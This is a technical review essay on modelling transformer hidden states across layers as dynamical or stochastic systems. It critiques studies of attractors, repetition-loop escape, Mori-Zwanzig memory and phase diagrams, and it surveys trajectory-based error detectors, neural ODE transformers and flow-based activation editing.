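The stronger evidence comes from activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Akarlar patched the newest token's state at one layer, just after the model generated its first token, and let the model continue. Each layer had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. Putting a state from a false run into a correct one had the largest effect at layer 20, where it led to a false answer in 87.5 percent of trials. The reverse patch had the largest effect at layer 24, where it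 led to a correct answer in 33.3 percent. Akarlar concludes that it is easy to move the model from a correct answer to a false one and hard to move it back.

The controls cover only the second direction. Patches from a different prompt, or from another false run, gave correct answers in 12.5 percent of trials, and fresh completions with no patch were correct in 10.4 percent. There is no corresponding control for correct runs, such as a patch from another correct run. The published results for all 28 layers suggest why this matters. They give the following averages:

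| Final answer | Correct state put into a false run | False state put into a correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16% | 15% |
| False | 67% | 68% |
| Neither | 17% | 17% |

The average outcome is the same in both patching directions. The asymmetry appears because Akarlar counts correct answers in one column and false answers in the other. If these prompts usually lead to false answers and a patch has little lasting effect, we would get the same numbers without an attractor. This could happen if the trials sampled new continuations without keeping the first token of the original run. The paper's description doesn't make clear whether they kept it.

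The best layers don't stand out from chance either. The standard deviation between layers was 6.5 percentage points for correction and 9.1 for corruption. If every layer had the same underlying rate, 24 independent trials per layer would give standard deviations of about 7.5 and 9.5 points.

Akarlar also reports that repeating the patch over four tokens raised the correction rate from 12.5 to 33.3 percent, and takes this as a sign that escape needs sustained effort. The rise is from 3 to 8 corrections in 24 trials, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The same single patch at layer 20 gave correction rates of 12.5, 20.8, 29.2 and 33.3 percent in different parts of the paper. Akarlar acknowledges that the samples are small and the choice of best layers is exploratory.

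Correction might be hard for a simpler reason. A patch changes one vector, but the earlier tokens remain in the text and attention keeps drawing on them. If the text already contains "Yangon", the model can recover the false answer from there. To test for an attractor in the hidden states, one could disturb a state slightly while holding the text fixed, then measure whether the difference shrinks over the following tokens.

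The study also claims that the prompt selects one of five regimes before generation begins. A linear rule applied to the prompt's last hidden state predicted how often the model would answer falsely, with a correlation of 0.78 across all prompts. But the correlation was −0.05 within the 22 prompts about invented people, places and theories, and −0.20 within the 14 with a false premise. The hidden state therefore mainly identifies the type of prompt. As with the four regimes of sentences, a label in the data can produce clusters that look like states of a dynamical system.

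### Escape from a repetition loop

Repetition is a clearer case of a path that gets stuck. A model that always picks the most probable token often ends up repeating a phrase or sentence until it reaches its length limit. Farid treats such a loop as a well and sampling a less probable token as an escape.

At each point in the loop, let Δ_y be the gap between the logit of the token that continues the loop and the logit of another token y. At temperature T, the probability of staying is

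1 / (1 + Σ_y exp(−Δ_y/T)),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. With only one alternative and a gap of 4, the chance of leaving is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 1.8 percent, at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it is 1/(1 + e⁸), or about 0.03 percent. If a loop has 20 tokens and each has the same gap, the chance of leaving during one full cycle is about 30 percent at T = 1 and 0.7 percent at T = 0.5.

When T is low, the chance of leaving at a given choice is close to exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the smallest gap. This has the same form as the Arrhenius law, in which a particle in a well of depth U, shaken by noise of strength D, escapes at a rate proportional to exp(−U/D). A plot of the logarithm of the escape probability against 1/T should therefore be a nearly straight line with slope −Δ.

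Farid tested this on the smallest GPT-2 and on Pythia-160M. He gave each model 40 prompts and had it pick the top token 320 times, and 37 prompts in each model ended in a loop. A typical loop was 22 or 23 tokens long. Because the text inside a loop is known in advance, he could calculate the escape probability at any temperature from the logits of that one run. For twelve GPT-2 loops, the slope of the line was 1.05 to 1.12 times the measured gap. The ratios are probably above 1 because alternatives with larger gaps also contribute. Survival rates in real sampling were within 0.07 of the calculated probabilities.

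This agreement is largely expected, because the law follows from the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities. The law would hold for any model that samples this way while in a loop, even one with random weights. The measurements show that the smallest gap is a good summary of all the alternatives at these temperatures, but they don't by themselves show that the hidden states lie in a well. The gap compares two scores at one moment, and the calculation doesn't use how hidden states near the path would move. The escape is also a jump rather than a diffusion, because a model leaves its loop with a single draw, while a particle climbs out of its well through many small kicks.

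How the gap changes over time, however, is a property of the trained models. In GPT-2 the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in a loop's second cycle to 2.33 by the sixth and 3.63 by the twentieth. In Pythia-160M it rose from 0.47 in the second cycle to 1.83 in the sixth and 2.77 by the tenth. Each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the text and makes the next repetition more likely. Farid compares this to a well that deepens while the particle sits in it.

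Whether a loop can last forever depends on how the gap grows. If the gap in cycle c is Δ₁ + γ ln c, the chance of leaving in that cycle at temperature T is roughly proportional to c^(−γ/T). When T is below γ, the sum of these chances over all cycles is finite, and the model has some chance of never escaping. When T is γ or higher, the sum is infinite and the model always escapes eventually. In the measured loops the gap levelled off, so a model that could write without limit would eventually escape at any temperature above zero.

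If the gap has levelled off at Δ and each cycle has one alternative at that gap, a loop has an even chance of surviving N cycles at a temperature of about Δ/ln(N/ln 2). For a gap of 4, that temperature is 1.5 for 10 cycles, 0.80 for 100 and 0.55 for 1,000. A temperature that looks too low to break a loop in a short text may therefore be high enough in a long one. In one of Farid's examples, GPT-2 sampled at a temperature of 0.55 fell into two loops and left each after more than a hundred tokens.

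## Where does the comparison with physical systems mislead?

In a Langevin equation for a grain in water, known facts about water justify each term. The noise has no memory because water molecules move much faster than the grain, the equation stays the same over time because the water's properties do, and the temperature determines the strength of the noise. Equations fitted to activations use the same terms, but most of these justifications don't apply to them.

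### The other tokens are not fast molecules

A water molecule's motion stops depending on its earlier motion within about a trillionth of a second. A grain one micrometre across takes tens of nanoseconds to lose its speed through friction, which is tens of thousands of times longer. Over that period, the molecular impacts add up to a normally distributed kick that hardly depends on the previous one. This difference in timescales makes white noise a good approximation of the impacts.

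In a forward pass, the other tokens take the place of the molecules, but they change no faster than the token we follow, because every token's activations change once per layer. If "savings" pushes "bank" in some direction at layer 5, "savings" is still in the text at layer 6 and can push "bank" the same way again.

In the 1960s, Robert Zwanzig and Hajime Mori worked out what remains when we remove variables from a deterministic system. The rate of change of the remaining variables has three parts. One depends on their present values, one on their past values (the memory term), and one on the starting values of the removed variables, which physicists usually treat as noise. Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026), in *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, derive all three for linear systems. In the simplest case we follow x and leave out y:

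dx/dt = ax + by, dy/dt = cx + gy.

Solving the second equation for y and inserting the result in the first gives

dx/dt = ax(t) + b exp(gt) y(0) + ∫₀ᵗ K(s) x(t − s) ds, with K(s) = bc exp(gs).

The equation is exact. It has memory because x changes y, and y later acts back on x. The kernel K(s) is the weight given to the value of x from s units of time earlier. If y decays quickly, say with g = −50, this weight falls to 37 percent of its initial value within 0.02 units of time, and the equation is almost memoryless, as it is for the grain.

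Tokens behave differently from physical systems. In the earlier model of two tokens with uniform attention, each token's velocity is the average of both positions, so all four coefficients are ½ and K(s) = ¼ exp(s/2), which means that the weight of a past state grows with its age. But older states were closer to the origin, since both tokens move away from it, and the two effects together roughly halve a past state's contribution for every 1.4 units of age. The tokens' distance from the origin roughly quadruples in the same 1.4 units, so the memory lasts about as long as the tokens take to move substantially.

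In GPT-2 and Llama, tokens attend only backward, so a token never influences the tokens that influence it. This simplifies the linear model, because c = 0 and the memory term vanishes. The context then acts only through b exp(gt) y(0), where y(0) is a single unknown number that is set by the text and enters at every depth. This is a continuous version of the "bank" example. An SDE that replaces this term with independent noise loses the persistence that Quemy found in the residuals of Pythia-160M.

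Whether the persistence counts as noise or as memory depends on how we fill in the missing variables. Wang and colleagues set them to zero. *Data-Driven Mori-Zwanzig* (2023), a study of air flow at hypersonic speeds, uses Mori's method, which in effect replaces them with the best linear estimate from the observed variables. Past states can then enter the memory term even with backward attention, if the hidden and observed variables are correlated at the start. The study also describes a discrete version with a limited number of past steps, which suits layers better than an integral. With either choice, an equation that uses only the present state of the observed variables has the wrong form unless the memory and noise terms are both zero, as *Memory-Conditioned Flow-Matching for Stable Autoregressive PDE Rollouts* (2026) points out.

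A model that includes the hidden states of all the tokens needs neither memory nor noise. A smaller model could track one token's hidden state and its previous step, which approximates its velocity. For example, if the first token moves according to dy/dt = y and the second according to dx/dt = ½(x + y), then y = 2 dx/dt − x, so the second token's position and velocity determine y. A real token has many predecessors, whose hidden states have a thousand or more dimensions, so one extra step would recover only part of their influence.

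In molecular simulations, models that keep many variables can retain most of the slow motion, according to *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026). The memory then decays rapidly, and most of the correction comes from the first term beyond the memoryless approximation. Keeping more variables may also help with language models. One could add the latest attention output or the average state of the earlier tokens to the SDE's variables, then check whether its residuals still correlate across layers.

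*The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning* (Venturi and Li, 2022) gives conditions under which a network's memory decays with the number of layers. The proof is for networks with particular kinds of random noise in the layers. A standard forward pass has no random noise, so the theorem does not establish that memory decays there.

### Long times in a short network

A particle in a potential well U(x), under noise of constant strength D, eventually has a probability density proportional to exp(−U/D), wherever it started. This requires the well to stay the same until the starting point no longer affects where the particle is likely to be. A transformer has only a few dozen layers, and they all differ, so its activations may never settle into such a density. Equilibrium, attractors and Lyapunov exponents therefore need finite-time versions, which can give the opposite answer to the usual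 long-time ones.

A positive finite-time Lyapunov exponent, like those measured in Pythia, doesn't establish chaos, because a difference between two states can grow for several layers and then shrink. Suppose every layer maps a point (x, y) to (0.5x + 5y, 0.5y). A difference of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.5) after one layer and (5, 0.25) after two. It stays longer than its original length through the fifth layer, then shrinks toward zero. The largest finite-time exponent over two layers is about +0.81 per layer, but the ordinary Lyapunov exponent is log 0.5, or about −0.69. Similarly, seeing states draw together over ten layers isn't enough to establish an attractor.

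Farid lists which concepts from nonlinear dynamics researchers have tested in language models. He found no study of limit cycles, phase transitions or noise-driven escape from a well that treats layers as time steps. He argues that a transition can't become sharp in a system with so few steps.

### Looped models

Some language models reuse one block of layers many times. For a given text, such a looped model applies the same map Φ in every loop:

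h(t+1) = Φ(h(t)).

A looped language model applies the same update rule Φ at every step, and we can run it for as many steps as we like. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a fixed point, where Φ(h*) = h*, as the sign that the model has finished reasoning.

Not all looped models reach a fixed point. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports measurements in which the states of Huginn approach fixed points and those of Ouro do not. Some developers keep the number of loops small and fixed without aiming for fixed points, while others train for fixed points and run many more loops. Convergence is therefore partly a design choice and doesn't follow from the architecture alone.

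*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that many looped models settle into a constant cycle. The looped block contains several layers, and the state follows the same path through them in every loop, so it looks like a fixed point when measured once per loop. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that models whose states don't settle fail when they run for more loops than they did in training.

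*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) reviews other studies that describe orbits and slow drifts, particularly for tokens that need more computation. Some states keep moving after their steps have become small, so small steps are weak evidence of convergence. If step t has length 1/t and all steps point the same way, the hundredth step has length 0.01, but the next hundred steps add about 0.69. It is also unclear whether an orbit contributes to the computation or is just slow to die out, since a rotation that shrinks by 1 percent per loop takes 69 loops to halve in size.

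Even at a fixed point, a looped model is not in thermal equilibrium. Grains in equilibrium keep moving while their density stays constant. In the looped model, the distribution of states stays constant because the state for each text has stopped at its own fixed point. That distribution depends on which texts we chose, so there is no reason to expect it to follow exp(−U/D).

### Layers as a clock

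Physicists measure time with a clock outside the system. The layer index is only a count. Any other increasing label would keep the states in the same order, but the choice of label affects the form of the fitted equation.

In the equation that Sarfati and colleagues fitted to GPT-2, the noise adds variance at a rate of aλ exp(λt), with λ = 0.18. If we use s = exp(λt) as the time variable instead, the noise adds variance at a constant rate a, and the drift changes from A(t)x to A(t)x/(λs). Both equations describe the same paths, so whether the noise grows exponentially or stays constant depends on the choice of time variable.

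A slowdown can disappear in the same way. In 156 runs of untrained networks, Song and colleagues found that the two numbers they use to summarize each document change more slowly with depth, at a rate of roughly 1/t at layer t. If depth is measured by log t instead, the rate is roughly constant. A residual network would tend to slow down like this even without a force that brings the motion to rest, just as the earlier random walk turned less and less with depth.

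The growth of the hidden states also affects the noise law. If we divide each state in the GPT-2 equation by exp(λt/2) and call the result z, the equation becomes

dz = (A(t) − ½λI)z dt + √(aλ) dW,

where I is the identity matrix. The noise is now constant, and there is an extra pull toward the origin of about 9 percent per layer. A physicist might describe the first version as a particle in a fluid that heats up, and the second as a particle in a bowl at constant temperature. The second seems closer to what the network uses, because each block reads a normalized copy of the state. If the mean square of the states also grows by about 20 percent per layer, the exponential noise law adds nothing to the fact that hidden states get longer.

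The best argument for using the layer index as time supports discrete steps, because it relies on each step being one real operation, an attention block followed by an MLP block. Many different continuous paths give the same activations at the layers. For example, if a layer rotates the points of a plane by 90 degrees, the continuous path could be a steady rotation of 90 degrees per layer, 270 degrees in the opposite direction, or 450 degrees. In a physical system, we could find the right one by measuring more often. A network has no states between layers to measure, so choosing the slowest rotation is a convention.

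### Which distances matter?

The Langevin equation for a grain uses ordinary distance in space. For hidden states, ordinary distance can be a poor guide to how much they differ in their effect on the network. Because of normalization, a block gives practically the same output for hidden states x and 2x, however far apart they are.

*Transformer as an Euler Discretization of Score-based Variational Flow* (Liao, 2026) removes the length of the hidden state and describes its motion on a sphere. In its version of the transformer, RMS normalization acts on the residual stream itself after every update. GPT-2 and Llama don't normalize the residual stream this way, so the spherical description omits the length of their hidden states.

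At the last layer there is an alternative to ordinary distance, which is to measure how much a movement changes the predicted probabilities. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, uses the Fisher information metric for this. For a small change v in the final hidden state, the squared distance is

vᵀWᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wv,

where W is the matrix that produces the logits and p is the vector of token probabilities. The formula gives the variance of the logit changes under the model's own predictions. If only two tokens are possible and v raises one logit by 1 relative to the other, the squared distance is p₁(1 − p₁), where p₁ is the probability of the first token. That is 0.25 when p₁ is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p₁ is 0.99, so the same movement matters about 25 times less when the model is nearly certain. Noise that is equally strong in every direction by ordinary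 distance can be very unequal by this measure.

### Energy and temperature

In a fluid, the molecules that kick a grain also slow it down. Einstein used this to relate the diffusion coefficient D to the temperature T and the friction coefficient γ by D = k_B T/γ, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. No similar relation is known between the drift and the noise in a transformer. As in the "bank" example, a different mix of texts changes both the fitted drift and the fitted noise.

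Some idealized attention layers do move tokens in a way that lowers an energy. Farid cites a 2021 proof by Sander and co-authors for attention with an unusual normalization, in which the weights each token receives add up to one, as well as the weights it gives, which already do in ordinary attention. With this change, the distribution of tokens follows the steepest descent of an energy, where the distance between two distributions is measured by how far the tokens have to move.

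The normalization matters because attraction energies between pairs of particles produce equal and opposite pulls. If three tokens sit on a circle at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, with β = 1 and identity matrices, then under ordinary attention the first token gives the middle one a weight of 0.35, but the middle one gives the first only 0.30. The extra normalization makes these weights equal. The simple particle model of Geshkovski and colleagues still has the energy function mentioned earlier, but each token climbs it at its own speed. In models like GPT-2, earlier tokens pull on later ones but aren't pulled back, so an energy of mutual attraction can't produce the motion.

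Liao's paper offers a different reading, in which a state climbs toward higher probability. Each token z in the context defines a probability landscape p(x|z), and the state moves by a weighted average of the uphill directions:

dx/dt = Σ_z q(z|x) ∇log p(x|z).

The weights q are the attention weights, which depend on the keys, and the uphill directions come from the values. The paper proves that if q(z|x) equals p(z|x), the true posterior under the same landscapes, then the state follows the steepest ascent of log p(x). For example, if two tokens in one dimension have values +1 and −1 and keys +1 and −1, the velocity is tanh x, which is the slope of the combined landscape log(eˣ + e⁻ˣ). Swapping the keys changes the velocity to −tanh x, so the state goes downhill.

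Trained models learn separate matrices for keys and values, so the two distributions need not match. Liao measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them in pretrained models. It stayed stable across the layers of Llama 3.2, but rose mildly in Qwen2.5 and steeply in Qwen3. Because the match worsens with depth in some models, it is poor support for an uphill flow in all of them. Quemy's negative log-density test in Pythia doesn't resolve whether the flow is uphill, because its density describes the hidden states of the whole vocabulary, while Liao's comes from the tokens of a single text.

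The word "temperature" can also mislead. In the exponential weights of attention, β acts as an inverse temperature, but attention is deterministic at every β. Changing β could change the fitted noise by changing how much context reaches a token, but not in any fixed proportion. In the particle model, when β is very large, a token attends almost only to itself, so the context adds little variation. When β = 0, it takes the average of all tokens, which may also vary little between long texts. The sampling temperature doesn't affect the hidden states of a given text.

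### A phase diagram for documents

Song and colleagues use much of this vocabulary. The axes of their phase diagram are the two summary numbers introduced earlier, u for how far a document stands out from the others and d_C for the effective number of directions in which its tokens vary. If δ is the offset between the document's average state and that of the 95 other documents, and C is the covariance matrix of its own tokens, then

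u = |δ|²/√(tr C²) and d_C = (tr C)²/tr C²,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the tokens vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, d_C = k. Doubling all the hidden states or rotating the whole space changes neither number, which avoids the problem of growing length. Song and colleagues also remove the first 16 positions and any token whose state is more than eight times the median length, so that massive activations don't dominate.

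In the second half of the layers, the eight trained models cluster around u = 1.08 and d_C = 117. They typically differ from their group's average by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 2 to 24 for groups of untrained networks. This clustering is striking, although five of the eight models belong to the Qwen family.

The term "working phase" is less informative than it sounds. Song and colleagues define it as the region where late-layer points from trained networks outweigh those from untrained ones among the 2,000 nearest points. Trained models therefore end up there partly by definition. Being in the region also doesn't show that a model is trained, because 89 percent of the late-layer points of an untrained Pythia-1.4B lie there too.

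They describe the training of Pythia-1.4B as a phase transition. Between training steps 256 and 512, the share of late-layer points in the region jumped from almost zero to a large majority. The carry-over coefficient α from their equation, which they interpret as Mori–Zwanzig memory, fell from about 0.54 to about −0.04. These changes are abrupt, but there are no saved checkpoints between the two steps, and the rate at which paths converge didn't jump. In physics, a phase transition becomes sharper as the system grows, so a comparable test would repeat the measurement in increasingly large models to see whether the change sharpens.

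The apparent attractor is hard to interpret because the models have a limited number of layers. Near the centre of the region, differences between paths shrink by 1.1 percent per layer, as mentioned earlier. At that rate, halving them would take 63 layers, but the models have only 28 to 48. Separate fits for each model gave a median rate of 2.7 percent, which would halve the differences in about 26 layers. Yet the typical trained model enters the region after only 11 percent of its depth. The weak pull measured near the centre can't explain such a quick arrival, so the early layers must have a stronger effect.

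Song and colleagues also assume that the average push depends on a document's position and not on the layer. They reason that activations at different layers usually occupy different positions, but this also makes the effects of layer and position hard to separate. Suppose three layers push every document by 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, regardless of its position. A document that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, and the pushes fit a force of (0.2 − x)/2, which seems to attract it to 0.2. But a document that starts at 1 would get the same pushes and move away from 0.2. The published robustness checks vary the grid, the documents and the architectures, but none lets the force depend on the layer.

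They call the ratio of the push to the noise a Péclet number, after a quantity that compares transport by a current with transport by diffusion. The ratio is about one half in the trained models, and they conclude that fluctuations dominate the motion in a single layer. But whether fluctuations dominate depends on how many layers are counted as one step. If the push stays constant and the noise is independent from layer to layer, the total push grows with the number of layers and the total noise with its square root, so over 16 layers the ratio is about 2.

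## What can be done with such models in practice?

These models can lead to useful tools even if the physical analogy behind them is poor. Researchers have treated the layers as a path in order to detect wrong answers, to design and train transformers, and to edit hidden states. Such a method is worth its extra complexity only if it outperforms the simplest alternative for the same job.

### Detecting wrong answers from steps

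Researchers usually look for errors in a model's activations with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of one layer. A probe trained on one set of questions often does badly on another. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by classifying steps, the differences between hidden states at consecutive layers, instead of the states themselves. The idea is that much of a hidden state reflects the wording of the text and hardly changes between layers, so it cancels in the subtraction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a question followed by one candidate answer and recorded every token's step at every layer. An LSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, then used these steps to estimate whether the answer was correct.

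They trained one detector on each of eight question sets and tested it on the sets it had not seen. It beat a linear probe on the middle layer in all eight cases, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. But the probe reads only the last token at one layer, while the LSTM reads all tokens at all layers and can learn nonlinear rules. For three of the training sets, Damirchi and colleagues also gave the LSTM the hidden states themselves, and gave the steps to a network that ignores their order. The average accuracies on unseen sets were:

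| Training set | Linear probe | LSTM on steps | LSTM on states | Steps without order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 73.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 72.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 76.8% | 69.9% | 72.7% |

The LSTM did better with states than with steps for two of the three training sets, though only slightly for ARC-Easy. Most of the gain over the probe therefore seems to come from reading more of the network. Even from steps, the LSTM can recover everything that a token gained from its context, because the steps add up to the token's last state minus its first.

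Damirchi and colleagues conclude from the last column that the order of the steps matters, but the network that ignores order also has no information about which layer each step came from. A step in the same direction may mean different things at layers 3 and 30, so labelling each step with its layer might recover much of the difference.

They also tried simple measures of motion, such as the length of each step and the angle between successive steps. Even when they used the correct answers to find the best rules, none of these measures consistently matched the accuracy of choosing the answer Llama gives the highest probability. Prompting is another strong baseline. With a few solved examples in the prompt, Llama averaged 75.7 percent over all nine test sets, and only three of the eight LSTM detectors had a higher average.

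### Adding location

The same step can mean different things depending on where it starts. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) therefore adds two features of the hidden state to the LSTM on steps. Both are taken at six layers and ignore the length of the state. The "region" feature records only which of 128 learned regions the answer's last token falls in. The "direction" feature is a compressed version of the direction in which each answer token's state points.

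The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B by counting how often the correct answer scored higher than every wrong one. It chose the probe's layer using validation data instead of fixing it in the middle. The average scores on unseen reasoning sets were:

| Training set | Linear probe | Steps only | Steps and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
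| OpenBookQA | 56.0% | 60.8% | 70.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 58.1% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| Social IQa | 55.3% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| HellaSwag | 45.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |

Location helps a lot in every row. The steps-only detector is a rerun of the earlier method, and it beats the better-chosen probe for five of the six training sets. But its scores are far below those in the earlier paper. Trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, it scored 62.2 percent, compared with 82.2 percent originally. A difference in scoring may explain part of this gap, so the two tables are not comparable.

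The paper also added the readings one at a time to a detector trained on ARC-Challenge. Averaged over the eight reasoning sets, steps alone scored 63.1 percent, steps with region 72.1, steps with direction 74.2, and all three 75.3. The ablation doesn't include a detector trained on location alone, so it doesn't show whether the steps are needed.

A variant that scores direction and steps separately suggests that the value of the steps depends on the task. On ARC-Challenge, direction alone reached 73.2 percent, steps alone 59.4 and the combination 75.1, so the steps added little. On VitaminC, which tests whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, steps did better than direction, at 60.3 against 53.1 percent, and the combination reached 65.0.

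The model's own probabilities are again an important baseline. Choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token scored 55.1 percent on the reasoning sets, well below the full detector's 73.1 percent. But this method beat the detector on three sets in which each wrong option changes one fact in a correct passage. It needs no additional training and scored 57.9, 72.3 and 74.6 percent, while the detector, which was trained only on reasoning questions, scored 51.9, 58.2 and 69.5 percent.

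*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* excluded TriviaQA and HaluEval because always choosing the shortest answer, which doesn't require a language model, scored 88.8 percent on TriviaQA and 95.9 percent on HaluEval.

Both papers tested detectors on supplied answers, so it is unclear how well the detectors would find errors in text that a model writes itself. Their success is evidence that activations at several layers contain information about correctness. It isn't evidence for an SDE, because neither detector contains a fitted drift or noise term.

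### Designing a transformer as a flow

Instead of giving each layer its own weights, Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural ODE Transformers*, made the weights a function of a continuous depth t. Ignoring a constant offset, each weight matrix has the form

W(t) = Σ_k e_k(t) B_k.

The B_k are learned full-size matrices, and a small network computes the numbers e_k(t) from t. The transformer is then an ODE by design, and its layers are Euler steps at chosen values of t.

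On a large collection of web text, this design had slightly lower perplexity than ordinary transformers of the same depth and width. Perplexity fell from 22.60 to 22.06 for the smallest model and from 10.17 to 9.68 for the largest, which was based on a one-billion-parameter Llama. The design needs many more parameters during training because it stores all the matrices B_k. With 144 of them, the medium-sized version has 1.86 billion parameters, compared with 345 million for the ordinary model. After training, one can compute the weights for each layer once and discard the B_k, so running the model takes no more computing resources than usual.

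With 144 matrices and only 24 layers, the formula can also give each layer almost any weights it needs, so the good perplexity doesn't show that smooth weights are as good as unrestricted ones. Tong and colleagues also found that their design and GPT worked best with different Adam settings, but in their largest comparison they trained both models with the setting that suited their design.

A version with the same weights at every depth had a perplexity of 36.27 on Wikipedia text, much worse than the 22.87 of the ordinary small GPT and the 22.84 of the design with changing weights. This is a problem for particle models that use one set of weights throughout, at least when they are meant to describe models that predict the next token.

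The main practical advantage of these models is that their depth can be changed after training, whereas an ordinary transformer has no rule for producing the weights of a layer between two existing ones. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 18 steps and then fine-tuned it on new text with 9, 12, 18 or 24. When they used LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, the versions with 12 or more steps had lower perplexity than a 24-layer GPT that went through the same two stages of training.

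Another way to use the ODE form is to change the numerical method. The Iterative Implicit Euler Transformer (2025) builds on the implicit Euler method, which evaluates the velocity at the end of the step instead of the start:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l+1)).

An implicit step has the unknown next state on both sides of its equation, so the model has to approximate that state by repeated evaluation. For a velocity of −0.5x, a start at x = 1 and a step size of 1, an ordinary Euler step gives 0.5, the implicit step gives 0.667, and the exact solution is 0.607. Repeated evaluation produces 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688, and converges to 0.667. With a velocity of −2x, the same procedure gives −1, 3 and −5, and diverges. Each repetition requires another pass through the block, so the right baseline is an ordinary transformer with the same total computation.

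### Training layers in parallel

The layers of a transformer normally run one after another, which limits how far extra processors can speed up a deep network. In *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers*, Jiang, Cyr and colleagues (2026) adapted a method for solving differential equations in parallel. They divide the layers into groups, guess the hidden states at the start of each group and run all the groups at once. A coarse network, which uses only every second or fourth layer and takes proportionally longer steps, then corrects the guesses. The same procedure approximates the gradients for training.

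The correction works well only if neighbouring layers do similar things. If two layers each shrink a state by 10 percent, together they turn 1 into 0.81, and a double-length step of the first layer gives 0.8. If the first layer adds 0.5 and the second subtracts 0.5, together they leave the state unchanged, but a double-length step of the first layer adds 1.

Jiang and colleagues trained a 128-layer BERT, a 20-layer GPT and a 32-layer image transformer. In all three, training with approximate gradients at first matched ordinary training and later diverged from it. A test of whether the corrections were still reducing the error detected the problem after about 70,000 batches for BERT, 6,000 for GPT and 1,000 for the image model. Switching to exact computation at that point brought the loss back in line with ordinary training.

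After fine-tuning on three language tasks, BERT models trained with and without the parallel phase differed in accuracy by 0, 0 and 1.2 percentage points. This is limited evidence that the parallel phase preserves accuracy, because the 128-layer model was hard to fine-tune, according to the paper, and two models that had both failed to learn a task could also have identical scores.

The speed-up grew with depth and the number of processors, although small models sometimes ran more slowly on two processors than on one. The total time saved also depends on how long the parallel phase lasts. If training runs twice as fast for the first tenth of its steps and at normal speed afterwards, the whole run takes 5 percent less time.

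Lauga, Chaumette and colleagues (2025), in *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers*, also used coarse networks, but to reduce total computation. They split a 12-layer transformer with 22 million parameters into two six-layer networks, one with the odd layers and one with the even. For the first 35 steps of training, they trained each small network for 100 steps between updates of the full one. After each round, they copied the new weights back into the full network and moved the neighbouring layers a quarter of the way toward them.

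The full network reached the same training loss as the standard method with 44 percent less computation. However, Lauga and colleagues used plain gradient descent with a peak learning rate of 0.0012, which is low for that optimizer, so the baseline may have been slow for reasons unrelated to depth. They didn't test Adam or measure performance on other tasks. They also didn't compare their method with training a shallow network first and then duplicating its layers, which can speed up training without using an ODE.

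### Why these designs say little about ordinary transformers

Two networks can predict text equally well with very different weights. In the model Tong and colleagues trained, the eigenvalues of the attention matrices changed smoothly with depth, because its weights are designed to be a smooth function of depth, t. They found no clear pattern in the ordinary transformers they trained for comparison.

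Jiang and colleagues also had to change GPT to make their method work well. During training, the first and last layers became much more sensitive to small changes in their input, so the method computes two layers at each end exactly. The updates from the 16 middle layers are multiplied by 1/16. This scaling, which GPT-2 doesn't use, leads to an ODE. The modified model had about the same loss as a version with all 20 layers scaled. A transformer can therefore learn well in a form close to an ODE, but training without these constraints may not produce that form.

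### Flows that generate or edit activations

Another group of methods trains differential equations on activations without using depth as time. In flow matching, one pairs a random noise vector x₀ with a real hidden state x₁ and marks points on the line between them:

x_s = (1 − s)x₀ + s x₁.

A neural network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from x_s and s. To generate a new activation, one starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocity from s = 0 to s = 1. If all the real states come from layer 12 of GPT-2, the point at s = 0.5 is a partly generated layer-12 state and does not correspond to layer 6.

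Diffusion models use an SDE for the same purpose. Researchers gradually add noise to real activations and train the model to reverse the process. The noise is independent from one moment to the next because the researchers add it themselves, so the independence assumption that causes problems across layers holds here.

The flow can edit an existing hidden state by starting from it instead of from noise. TruthFlow (2025) uses flow matching to learn corrections that move hidden states associated with false answers toward those associated with truthful answers. Its time variable measures progress through the correction.

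The simplest baseline is to add one fixed vector to every hidden state, usually the average difference between the two groups. If every state needs the same correction, the ideal flow has constant velocity and gives the same result. A flow can do better only if different questions need different corrections and the starting state contains enough information to determine which correction to apply.

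Latent Flow Transformer replaces some layers of Pythia-410M with a flow from those layers' input to their output, which makes it closer to a model of how activations change across layers. But the training method determines the points in between, so they need not resemble the hidden states of the removed layers.

### Could an SDE replace some of the layers?

A fitted equation would be most useful if it could replace layers with less computation. Yoo's results suggest that a good R² is not enough to show this. A more direct test would be to run the real model up to some layer, use the equation to predict the activations several layers later, and then run the remaining layers. On new texts, the next-token probabilities should stay close to the original model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the increase in loss.

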